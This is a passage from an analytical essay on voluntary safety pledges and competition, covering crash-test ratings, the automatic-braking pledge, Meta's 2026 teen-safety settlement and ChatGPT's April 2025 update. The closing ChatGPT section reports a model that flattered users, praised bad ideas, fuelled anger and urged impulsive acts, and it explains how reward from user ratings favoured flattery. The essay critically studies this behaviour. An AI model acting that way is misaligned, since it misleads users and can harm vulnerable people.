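Small Japanese cars, then popular for their fuel economy, did badly in the crash tests. Claybrook warned their makers at a 1978 conference in Paris. When NHTSA released the scores the following spring, the companies had statements ready about how they were upgrading their cars. The legal standard had not changed, but buyers could now compare one small car with another. NHTSA also printed the results in a free booklet, and 450,000 viewers of one television show asked for a copy.

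Claybrook founded the programme, so she is not a neutral judge of it, but the test results did improve. In a study for NHTSA, Kahane (1994) checked whether better scores meant fewer deaths by examining 396 fatal head-on collisions between cars whose drivers both wore seat belts. Both cars were in the same crash, so it matters little which driver had been more careful beforehand. Kahane adjusted for the cars' weights and the drivers' age and sex, and found that the driver of the car with a good score was 20–25% less likely to die than the driver of the car with a poor one.

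Newer cars were also safer. In 241 collisions between a car from the 1979–82 model years and one from 1983–91, 146 drivers of the older cars died, when weight, age and sex predicted 126.6. In the newer cars 132 died, when the prediction was 147.1. The risk in the newer cars was therefore 22% lower:

1 − (132 ÷ 146) ÷ (147.1 ÷ 126.6) = 0.22.

Kahane did not say how much of this improvement the ratings caused, and other analyses of crash records have found little or no link between a car's score and real injuries. The ratings clearly changed how cars performed in the test, but their effect on the road is less certain.

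Crash-test ratings also became less effective as scores rose. GAO found that by 2005 scores differed so little between cars that the programme gave companies little reason to improve further. The Consumer Federation of America (2019) called the problem "starflation". NHTSA planned to add pedestrian braking and other new technologies to its ratings for the 2026 model year, but delayed this by a year after carmakers complained that it had not published the pedestrian test procedures (Claims Journal, *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates*, 2025).

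### Strengthening the side that gets tested

IIHS responded to rising scores with harder tests. Its older frontal test crashed 40% of the car's width into a barrier, and by 2012 almost every model did well. That year it introduced a "small overlap" test, in which only the outer 25% of the front hits the barrier, at 40 mph. The test imitates clipping a tree or another car's corner, where the impact misses the main structure that absorbs a crash. In an early round, 11 of 13 small SUVs got one of the two lowest ratings.

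Carmakers responded quickly. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 companies had changed the structure of 97 vehicles within four years, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned the top rating of "good".

IIHS had always run the test on the driver's side. In 2016 its engineers tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. One performed at the level of a good rating, three were acceptable, two marginal and one poor. The 2015 Toyota RAV4 did worst. The barrier pushed its structure up to 13 inches further into the cabin than in the driver-side test, and the door came open. According to the IIHS rating page, Toyota had reinforced the driver's side after the 2013 redesign but not the passenger's side.

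The RAV4 did equally well on both sides in the older 40% test. Countries that drive on the left run that test on the right-hand side of the car, so a company selling worldwide has to protect both sides. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, so it is hard to explain the gap between the two sides by anything but the test itself.

Still, Toyota had not made passengers less safe than before. IIHS had encouraged companies to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly, since every car has a driver and many carry no passenger. Unlike the ventilation holes in low-tar cigarettes, the reinforcement gave real protection, though only to the driver. The remedy was also fairly simple, and IIHS adopted it by starting to rate the passenger's side.

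### What the carmakers promised

Carmakers with more than 99% of the American market made the 2016 pledge. Each promised to put automatic braking on at least 95% of its vehicles weighing up to 8,500 pounds when loaded, starting with the production year that began in September 2022. The pledge allowed two more years for vehicles with manual transmissions and three more for pickups and vans between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds.

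The performance threshold was low. Each company had to attest that its systems met a standard taken from two IIHS tests, in which a car approaches a target at 12 mph in one and 25 mph in the other. The system had to cut the car's speed by 10 mph in one test or by 5 mph in both, so a car that approached at 25 mph and hit the target at 15 mph could pass. The system also needed a warning that met some of NHTSA's requirements for alerting drivers in time.

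Each year the companies reported what share of their vehicles had the system, and IIHS published the figures. Four companies had reached the 95% target by 2019. IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) reported that ten had done so a year later, but five others had equipped fewer than half of their vehicles. The count rose to 12 in 2021, 15 in 2022 and all 20 in 2023. The 2022 and 2023 figures come from IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). Each reporting year runs from September to August, and some companies that had already met the target repeated an earlier figure.

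| Company | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai, Nissan, Subaru, Tesla, Volvo | 100% | 100% |
| Mitsubishi | 99% | 100% |
| BMW | 99% | 99% |
| Ford | 98% | 98% |
| Mercedes-Benz | 97% | 100% |
| Stellantis | 96% | 96% |
| Audi, Mazda, Toyota, Volkswagen | over 95% | over 95% |
| Kia | 94% | 100% |
| Honda | 93% | 100% |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 75% | 99% |
| General Motors | 73% | 98% |
| Maserati | 71% | 96% |
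| Porsche | 70% | 96% |

Every company met the deadline, but four were at 75% or below the year before. IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) reported that Stellantis, which makes Jeep and Ram vehicles, had been at 43% in 2021. Honda fell to 93% in 2022 after meeting the target earlier. Price doesn't explain which companies came last, since Porsche and Maserati sell some of the most expensive cars on the list.

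The companies met the final target, for heavier vehicles, in 2026. This part of the pledge had a loophole, because the 95% target applied to a company's whole output. A company that built a million vehicles, 40,000 of them heavy, could comply without equipping any of the heavy ones. In 2023 GM already met the combined target with automatic braking on only 6% of its heavy vehicles. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis equipped all of their heavy vehicles.

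### Effect on crashes

IIHS found that automatic braking combined with a collision warning cut rear-end crashes by half. It compared police-reported crashes of cars that had the system as an option with those of the same models without it. This removes most differences between models, but buyers who pay extra for a safety feature may also drive more carefully. Their careful driving alone is unlikely to explain a reduction that large. IIHS also estimated that automatic braking with pedestrian detection reduces pedestrian crashes by 25–27%.

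The expected effect of the pledge itself was much smaller. IIHS expected it to prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025. Americans had about 2.2 million rear-end crashes in 2019, so the crashes prevented over the whole period would equal less than 2% of that year's total. New cars replace old ones slowly, and many would have had automatic braking without the pledge. A car that barely passed the 25 mph test may also give less protection than the ones IIHS studied.

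### Why the pledge held

Outsiders could check the pledge by counting the cars that had automatic braking. The chemical industry's Responsible Care codes were harder to check because their goal was better practices in general. Consumer Reports helped monitor compliance with the braking pledge, and the yearly figures showed which companies were behind.

The same organisations rewarded companies that did well. IIHS made pedestrian detection part of the criteria for its safety awards, and Consumer Reports gave extra points to models with good automatic braking as standard. NHTSA had decided in late 2015 to recommend automatic braking in its ratings. Any company that wanted to advertise a safety award therefore had a commercial reason to install it, besides its pledge.

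Ratings alone had achieved less with earlier devices. NHTSA's final rule requiring automatic braking, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, says that only about 70% of vehicles had electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, when the agency recommended it through its ratings but did not require it. The figure for rear-view technology was similar. Automatic braking reached about 90% in 2022. The comparison is rough because these devices differed in cost and appeal, but it suggests that the pledge did more than the ratings would have done alone.

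Low cost probably helped too. By 2024 NHTSA expected most cars to need only better software to meet a much stricter standard, and 5% to need another sensor. It estimated the total cost at $354 million a year, a little over $20 per new vehicle. This suggests further progress had become cheap, but the estimate covers improvements to systems already in cars, so it is little guide to what the first ones cost in 2016.

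The threat of regulation is harder to separate from the pledge. NHTSA could have required automatic braking at any time under the 1966 safety act, and in November 2021 Congress ordered it to do so. GM and Porsche did most of their catching up after that. They may have been meeting the 2022 deadline or preparing for a requirement they now knew was coming. The deadline seems to explain the timing better, since the requirement did not yet have a compliance date. Neither the deadline nor the requirement was pressing for the four companies that finished in 2019, and they would probably have installed the system anyway.

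Competition gave the companies little reason to break the pledge. Nearly every competitor had signed it, so a company that added the cost of automatic braking to its cheapest models could expect the others to do the same, and it could check the yearly figures to see whether they had. In the two-firm example, A keeps its safeguard if it is confident enough that B will too, and the companies could get that confidence from watching one another's progress.

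### Did the pledge delay a stronger rule?

According to NHTSA, the vast majority of deaths, injuries and property damage occur in crashes above 25 mph, the highest speed the pledge covered. The pledge also required nothing for pedestrians, whose deaths rose from 4,302 in 2010 to 6,272 in 2019. Critics could reasonably say the industry got credit for safety by promising something easy.

Most companies went beyond the low threshold. IIHS added a pedestrian test in 2019, later extended it to night-time, and in 2024 replaced its original braking test with one at higher speeds. Many 2019 and 2020 models could already avoid a collision at speeds above those in NHTSA's tests. But some companies did little more than they had to. In 2022 about 90% of new vehicles had automatic braking but only about 65% met the tests in NHTSA's ratings, so roughly a quarter probably had a system too weak to pass.

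It is harder to tell whether the pledge delayed regulation. The Congressional Research Service's *Issues with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* describes NHTSA as using voluntary agreements alongside ordinary rulemaking to cope with rapidly changing technology. But the agency did not propose a braking rule until 2023, seven years after the pledge, and only because Congress had told it to. With the companies already installing the system, a rule must have looked less urgent. On the other hand, a rule written in 2016 would have had to suit the technology of the time, and might have been almost as weak as the pledge.

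The case for a binding standard is strongest for pedestrians, because the system protects someone other than the car's buyer. NHTSA doubted that ratings would spread pedestrian braking as quickly as they had spread protection against rear-end crashes.

### The 2024 rule and the industry's challenge

NHTSA's final rule, issued in May 2024, requires new cars and light trucks to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at test speeds of up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The brakes must respond to an imminent collision with another vehicle at up to 90 mph. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent about 24,000 injuries a year. It gave companies until September 2029 to comply.

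The industry had kept its pledge, but it fought the rule. Toyota, Volkswagen and the carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, were among those that asked NHTSA to reconsider (NHTSA, 2025). The agency made minor changes and kept the deadline. The Alliance's president called this "a disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), the Alliance sued in January 2025, three days before the Trump administration took office and froze new regulations. The court put the case on hold in February while the government reviewed the rule.

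The companies objected to the standard, including its cost and the risk that cars would brake when they shouldn't. Fear of losing customers to a less careful rival cannot explain their opposition, since the rule binds every seller equally. Ford's and GM's rivals had agreed to the pledge on much easier terms.

On 24 November 2026 the government proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. NHTSA justified the delay in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* by saying that 2025 models still could not reliably avoid collisions at high speed or in poor light. Two years earlier the agency had judged the standard achievable, partly because many older models did well in its tests. Both findings can be true, because a system that often stops in time may still fail too often to meet a legal requirement. But the administration had also changed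 in between, and the new one favoured lighter regulation.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the delay unnecessary because the 2024 rule already gave the companies more than five years to comply. The group, an alliance of insurers and safety organisations, also found it odd that the same department was hurrying to approve driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking. By NHTSA's 2024 estimate, the rule would save about 700 lives over two years, although the delay should lead to fewer deaths than that because many cars will meet the standard early.

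The public has 60 days to comment on the proposal once it is formally published. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA makes the change final.

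## Facebook and Instagram

Outsiders could check the automatic braking pledge by counting equipped cars, but nobody publishes comparable figures on how well Facebook and Instagram protect their users. Much of the evidence therefore comes from leaked documents and lawsuits. Meta, which was called Facebook until October 2021, owns both apps. It earns nearly all its money from advertising, so it would want as much of people's time as it could get even if it had no rivals.

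### Friends before viral videos

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the news feed would show more posts from friends and family and fewer from businesses and publishers. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook, and the company's shares fell by more than 4% the next day. Weeks later he told investors that earlier changes, including showing fewer viral videos, had cut use by about 50 million hours a day, or about two minutes for each of Facebook's 1.4 billion daily users.

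Internal documents suggest a more commercial motive. Hagey and Horwitz reported in the Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021) that comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017, and that Facebook hoped the new feed would reverse the decline. Facebook accepted less passive viewing to get more interaction. The new system ranked posts partly by the responses they were likely to get, and a long comment counted 30 times as much as a like.

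Facebook's own researchers found that angry and misleading posts did well under this system. In spring 2020 the company stopped giving extra weight to political and health posts that were likely to spread through long chains of resharing. According to the documents, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change to other subjects if it would noticeably reduce interaction.

TikTok became a major American app only after absorbing another service, Musical.ly, in August 2018, too late to explain Facebook's decision that year to favor posts from friends. It probably had more to do with the later reversal of that decision. In 2022 Zuckerberg told investors that apps like TikTok were growing very quickly. Later that year he said about 15% of the Facebook feed came from accounts people did not follow, and that this share would more than double by the end of 2023. Competition therefore helped undo the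 preference for friends, though that preference had not clearly made Facebook safer.

### Hidden like counts

In 2019 Instagram began hiding like counts from some users, first in Canada and then in several other countries. These users could still see the counts on their own posts. The trial, known internally as Project Daisy, was meant to make Instagram feel less like a competition. Adam Mosseri, who ran Instagram, said he would accept some harm to the business if it improved people's well-being. Former employees told CNBC that the company also hoped people would post more often if others couldn't see that a post had done badly.

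The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (2021) reported that hiding likes had not improved overall measures of well-being. Executives still thought that launching the feature would show the press and parents that Instagram cared about its users. In May 2021 Instagram made hidden likes an option that users had to turn on. It said that some people liked the change, while others were annoyed because they used like counts to see what was popular.

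The company chose not to make this protection the default, but there is little reason to blame a rival for that choice. Users disagreed about the feature, and the company's own research only weakly supported overruling those who disliked it.

### Limits on viral posts in 2020

Around the November 2020 US election, Facebook used emergency controls that employees called "break glass" measures. It limited the spread of posts that its software flagged as likely to break the rules, before anyone had reviewed them, and gave more weight to established news publishers. It removed many of these controls after the election and put some back during the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

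Frances Haugen, a former product manager who leaked the internal documents, told Congress that Facebook had turned the protections off because it put growth before safety. Facebook replied that it had always meant the measures to be temporary and that they also restricted harmless posts. It had kept some of the measures, and in January 2021 it made its policy of not recommending political groups permanent.

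The best evidence of a trade-off comes from a related experiment, which Roose, Isaac and Frenkel described in the New York Times in November 2020. Facebook trained software to recognise posts that users would consider "bad for the world" and showed those posts to fewer people. People saw fewer of them but also opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a weaker version, which left more of these posts in the feed but did not reduce visits, and Facebook adopted it.

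Facebook weakened a protection after measuring how much it reduced engagement. The reported discussions were about visits to Facebook, not about TikTok or any other rival. A company with no competitors would still lose advertising revenue if people put down their phones, so a drop in visits does not show that competition was the cause without evidence of where the users went.

For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to study more than 20,000 consenting adults on each app for three months around the 2020 election. They randomly gave some users a feed that showed the newest posts first instead of posts picked by an algorithm. These users spent much less time on the app, and those on Instagram spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. A company that made Instagram less absorbing could therefore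 expect to lose some of its users' time to rivals. However, the chronological feed also contained more material from untrustworthy sources, so it was not clearly safer.

### Why users don't leave

The risk of losing users who dislike what these apps do to them puts only weak pressure on the companies to improve. Two experiments help explain why.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, recorded the screen time of about 2,000 American adults with Android phones for 12 weeks in 2020, focusing on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They randomly offered some participants the equivalent of $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of these over about three weeks. They gave others a tool for setting daily limits that were hard to override on the spot.

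The payments reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments ended, the paid participants still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group, which suggests that use is partly a habit. The self-imposed limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, although nobody was paid to set them. People with perfect self-control would not have needed these limits.

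Allcott and his co-authors estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This estimate is less certain than the measured fall in screen time because it depends on their economic model and on a sample recruited through advertisements during the pandemic, but it gives some idea of the size of the internality. A platform that helped people use it as little as they wished could lose a large part of its audience.

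In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues studied people who stay on social media because their friends do. They asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers could carry out their choices. On average, students wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram while everyone else stayed.

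The researchers then asked the students about deactivating accounts across their whole university, including their own. On average, the students would pay $28 for this to happen on TikTok and $10 on Instagram. They therefore valued deactivating TikTok together $87 more than deactivating it alone, which they had treated as a $59 loss. Bursztyn and his co-authors estimated that 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the app existed.

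The students judged whole apps rather than particular features, and older users may feel differently. Still, the result shows that a product's popularity doesn't prove its users are happy with it. It also suggests that a safer competitor would struggle to attract users one at a time, because each would have to leave their friends behind.

### Too little competition or too much

O'Grady and Scott Morton (2025), in *Digital Platform Safety and the Problem of Variable Costs*, argue that large platforms neglect safety because they face too little competition. A dominant company can let its service get worse without losing many customers, because they have no better alternative. By contrast, O'Grady and Scott Morton write, if Coca-Cola announced it had stopped testing its drinks, its customers would promptly switch to Pepsi. Safety is also expensive because it often requires people to review posts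 or check facts, and the cost grows with the amount of material.

O'Grady and Scott Morton's main example is Meta's announcement in January 2025 that it would stop using outside fact-checkers. Zuckerberg admitted that Meta would catch less harmful material as a result. They think Meta made the change to please the incoming Trump administration, and could do so without risk to itself only because of its monopoly power.

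The example has limits. They also cite Elon Musk's layoffs of most of the content moderators at Twitter, now X, which is much smaller than Facebook and had more reason to fear losing users. They argue that platforms would already have improved safety if that were profitable, but the same reasoning applies to any company, with or without rivals. If users cannot tell how an app affects their mental health, more choice won't help them pick the safer one.

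There is also dispute over whether Meta is a monopoly. In November 2025 a federal judge, James Boasberg, ruled against the FTC, which had sued to break up the company. He found that TikTok and YouTube competed with Facebook and Instagram for people's time, and that Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook looking at posts from friends. The FTC appealed.

If Meta competes with the owners of TikTok and YouTube, more competition might make the apps worse, as it does in Ichihashi and Kim's model of addictive platforms. In the 2020 experiment, Instagram users shifted to TikTok and YouTube, which fits that view but does not show that Meta would have chosen a gentler design if it had owned all three apps.

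Each argument probably fits a different kind of protection. Weak competition is a plausible explanation for firing fact-checkers, because the cut saves a company money even if nobody spends more time on the app. A limit on daily use reduces the minutes a company can sell to advertisers, and some of the lost time may go to a rival. O'Grady and Scott Morton would not rely on competition alone in either case, since they want the government to set safety standards, as it does for cars.

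### The 2026 verdicts

Juries began making companies pay for these design choices in March 2026. In New Mexico, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about dangers to children on its apps. The next day, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who had used their services since childhood. It awarded her $6 million and held Meta responsible for 70% of the harm. TikTok and Snap, the maker of Snapchat, had settled with her before the trial.

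The Los Angeles award was tiny for companies of that size, but many other people had similar claims. The lawyers sued over the design of the apps, including endless feeds and autoplay, which let them get around a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. Families suing chatbot makers now use similar arguments.

In August a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund to reduce harm to young people. EPIC, a privacy group, put the total at nearly $1 billion. The state also won a $25 billion judgment against Meta in a separate case about data privacy. Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap settled the first federal test case brought by a school district, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies.

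### Meta's settlement with 47 states

A larger trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. Four states presented their case first, seeking about $200 billion in penalties as well as changes to Facebook and Instagram. On 26 August, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories without admitting wrongdoing. Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers suspended the trial and entered the judgment the same day, so the settlement is a binding court order.

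Most of the new rules apply to users under 18. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes a daily limit of two hours and a block on use between midnight and 6am, both of which only a parent can lift. Meta must mute most notifications at night and during school hours, and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It must also hide like counts from teenagers by default, which Instagram decided against in 2021.

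Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) adds that the two-hour limit covers Facebook and Instagram together, even if a teenager has several accounts. Direct messages are exempt from the limit and the night block. Teenagers can choose a feed without personalised recommendations and turn off autoplay, but both are optional. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, pointed out that the settlement does not restrict infinite scroll.

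The rules depend on Meta knowing who is under 18. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that within a year Meta must be able to tell adults, teenagers and children under 13 apart with a set level of accuracy. Most of the terms last ten years, but the time limits last only five, according to the Alaska Department of Law.

An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies. The auditor can examine internal documents and raw data, interview staff and report concerns directly to a committee of up to six attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but it can ignore the auditor's other recommendations. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), parents and the rest of the public will see summaries. The full reports will apparently stay confidential.

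Meta will pay the states in annual instalments over ten years. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* calculates a guaranteed total of $12.19 billion and a maximum of $17.21 billion, including $459 million for older privacy claims. Meta's own total of about $18 billion also covers a separate settlement with Texas. The company took in about $200 billion in 2025, so even the maximum would be less than 1% of that revenue a year. Rossini (2026), in *Meta’s $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*, also sees the deal as an attempt to constrain TikTok and YouTube.

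### The clause about YouTube and TikTok

The remaining $5.02 billion, about 30% of the main payment, depends on what Meta's competitors do. Meta says YouTube and TikTok must both introduce a one-hour daily limit for teenagers, a night block and better age checks. Each must also match the money Meta is holding back, which Meta puts at about $5.3 billion. Half of that money is tied to YouTube's payment and half to TikTok's.

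Meta's own rules for teenagers would then become stricter.

| | Now | If rivals adopt similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Daily limit** | Two hours across both apps | One hour |
| **Night block** | Midnight to 6am | 10pm to 7am |
| **Maximum payment to the states** | $12.19 billion | $17.21 billion |

Alaska's summary describes the lower limit as 60 minutes on each platform. If that is right, a teenager who uses only Instagram would lose an hour, but one who splits their time equally between Instagram and Facebook could still spend two hours a day on them.

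Competitors can meet the requirement for similar protections by signing a comparable settlement, becoming subject to a law with equivalent rules, or adopting the protections voluntarily and letting someone verify that they have. Bansal and Hendrix include Snap among the companies that must be covered, whereas Meta's description of the payments mentions only YouTube and TikTok. If a similar new app attracted at least 5 million teenagers who used it for 30 minutes a day, four months in a row, the industry might no longer count as having adopted the rules.

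Meta said it involved its rivals because teenagers "simply move to another" app when one restricts them. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, agrees that matching rules would reduce any competitive disadvantage to Meta. The company had not named a rival as the reason for a weaker protection in its earlier decisions on the news feed, like counts and viral posts. This time, it accepted that it could run a one-hour limit but agreed to do so only if its main competitors did the same.

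That does not prove that teenagers would leave in large numbers, and Meta had other reasons to like the clause. The promise costs Meta nothing if its rivals refuse, and it draws attention to companies that face similar accusations. It also let both sides announce a larger total than Meta may ever have to pay. Swift and Dinzeo (2026) noted in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice* that the deal could push rivals to accept the same rules while leaving Meta's recommendation business largely intact.

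The clause gives the states a financial reason to pursue those rivals. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls it a bounty that a company pays officials to impose rules on its competitors, and could find no precedent for it. When Philip Morris supported a national standard for fire-safe cigarettes, it also wanted its rivals to bear the same costs, but it did not offer the government billions of dollars if that happened.

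Keller also objects that the states used a private deal to get rules that the First Amendment's protection of free speech might not let them impose by law. The First Amendment could also make it harder to bind YouTube and TikTok through legislation. Gonzalez Rogers asked how likely the extra payments were to fall due, since the other companies were not part of the case. The lawyers replied that several states were already suing those companies or working on new laws.

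### TikTok and YouTube since August

Two days after the settlement, YouTube, TikTok and Snap had still not said publicly whether they would join (Swift, 2026). On 25 September, TikTok settled with Alabama just before a trial was due to start. *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million* (Associated Press, 2026) describes terms much like Meta's, including a two-hour daily limit, a block from midnight to 6am and prompts to take a break. Keller judged TikTok's product changes considerably weaker than Meta's.

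The Alabama deal does not appear to meet Meta's conditions. It covers teenagers in only one state, its limit is two hours instead of one, and the payment is far below $5 billion. The deal has its own incentive, because Alabama will receive another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with TikTok. If many states accept similar terms, TikTok could have protections close to Meta's current ones without triggering Meta's stricter ones.

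A lenient settlement with a rival could also loosen Meta's terms. According to Bansal and Hendrix, if a competitor settles comparable claims with a state on better terms, that state must adjust its agreement with Meta to match, which keeps Meta from being at a disadvantage. Conversely, any stricter terms that Meta accepts from one state apply to all of them within 30 days.

In November YouTube was close to settling with school districts across the country, according to Claims Journal's *YouTube Finalizing Multibillion-Dollar Settlement With Schools Over Social Media Addiction Claims* (2026). The settlement could cost $3 billion, according to Campbell's *YouTube could pay $3 billion to settle social media addiction lawsuits* (2026). That money would go to schools, so it would probably not count as the matching payment to the states. Meta still faces claims from school districts and individuals,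 which its deal with the states did not resolve. The next federal trial over a school district's claims, those of Tucson, Arizona, is due in January 2027.

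## ChatGPT and flattery

Facebook weakened a limit on harmful posts after an experiment showed that the limit reduced visits. OpenAI faced a similar choice in April 2025, when tests showed that users liked a new version of ChatGPT but OpenAI's own testers had doubts. The company went with the test results and released the version, then withdrew it within days because it was too flattering.

OpenAI had already voluntarily adopted a safety rule against flattery. Under its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, the assistant exists "to help the user, not flatter them", as quoted in Fortune.

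### The April 2025 update

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT. To update it, engineers built many versions, narrowed them to a handful with tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those on some users. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said users preferred the answers of one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

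Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and said it felt off. HH praised users extravagantly and was too eager to keep the conversation going. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms that some expert testers had doubts and that the company launched the update anyway because users in the A/B test liked it. OpenAI did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before release, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

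OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged more serious problems, including that the model had fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday it changed the model's hidden instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

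The employees' account shows that OpenAI put approval metrics ahead of its testers' judgement, but it does not show that a rival caused the decision, and the same is true of Facebook's limit on harmful posts. The missing test may have been due to neglect, since OpenAI was already researching related problems but had not yet made that research part of its release process.

OpenAI's withdrawal of HH is evidence against the idea that competition always erodes protections. HH had done best on the company's own measures, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because its most vocal users ridiculed it. Flattery is also easier for outsiders to detect than a rushed safety test, because anyone can post a screenshot of it.

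The rollback only partly solved the problem. OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March, because it did not want to lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hundreds of millions of people therefore went back to a model that was still too flattering by his own account.

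### How users' ratings changed the model

OpenAI trains a model partly by having it write answers, scoring them and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the primary signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

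In a hypothetical example, someone shows ChatGPT a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 8 out of 10 on the primary signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9.

| Weight on user approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| **50%** | 6.0 | 7.0 |

Training favours the candid answer when user approval has a weight of 20%, and the flattering answer when it has a weight of 50%, even though the primary signal still scores the flattering answer lower. The switch comes at 37.5%, so several changes that each shift the weight slightly could together change how the model behaves.

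The model's hidden instructions may also have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. A hacker posted what he said was the message. According to Fortune (2025), it told the model to "match the user's vibe". If the message was genuine, OpenAI could fix that part of the problem quickly, but undoing the effects of training required a return to the older model.

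A user who gives a thumbs-up to praise for a business idea does not yet know whether the business will fail. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's personality block a launch even when A/B tests look good. Blocking launches for personality problems would have stopped HH, but outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI keeps this promise because they don't see the versions it rejects.

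### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. By late November the Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and several families had sued over deaths. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

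Many users hated the change. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Other complaints had little to do with warmth. OpenAI had removed the older models without warning, which disrupted people's work, and some users suspected it was sending their questions to cheaper models.

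Within three days Altman said GPT-4o would come back, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these customers had wanted more time to move their work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

OpenAI could not have learned in three days how many customers it was losing to rivals. It may have feared such losses, or simply wanted to stop subscribers from cancelling. GPT-5 remained the default and only paying subscribers could choose the old model, so most people kept the less validating one.

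### The Code Orange memo

In October 2025, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe it based on accounts from four employees with access to OpenAI's internal messages. Turley wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

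This is the evidence on ChatGPT's personality that comes closest to linking a safety choice to competition, because Turley mentioned rivals and the safer model's weak appeal together. But in the reported passages, he does not tell employees to make ChatGPT more flattering. A company can also gain 5% more daily users through faster answers, new features or better marketing.

ChatGPT faced real competitive pressure. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, ChatGPT grew from under 400 million weekly users in January 2025 to nearly 800 million by August. Its growth may then have slowed, while some rivals grew faster. Fortune (2026) reported that the market share of Google's Gemini chatbot app had risen from 14.7% to 25.2%, and that Elon Musk's Grok chatbot app had gone from 1.6% to 15.2% in a year.

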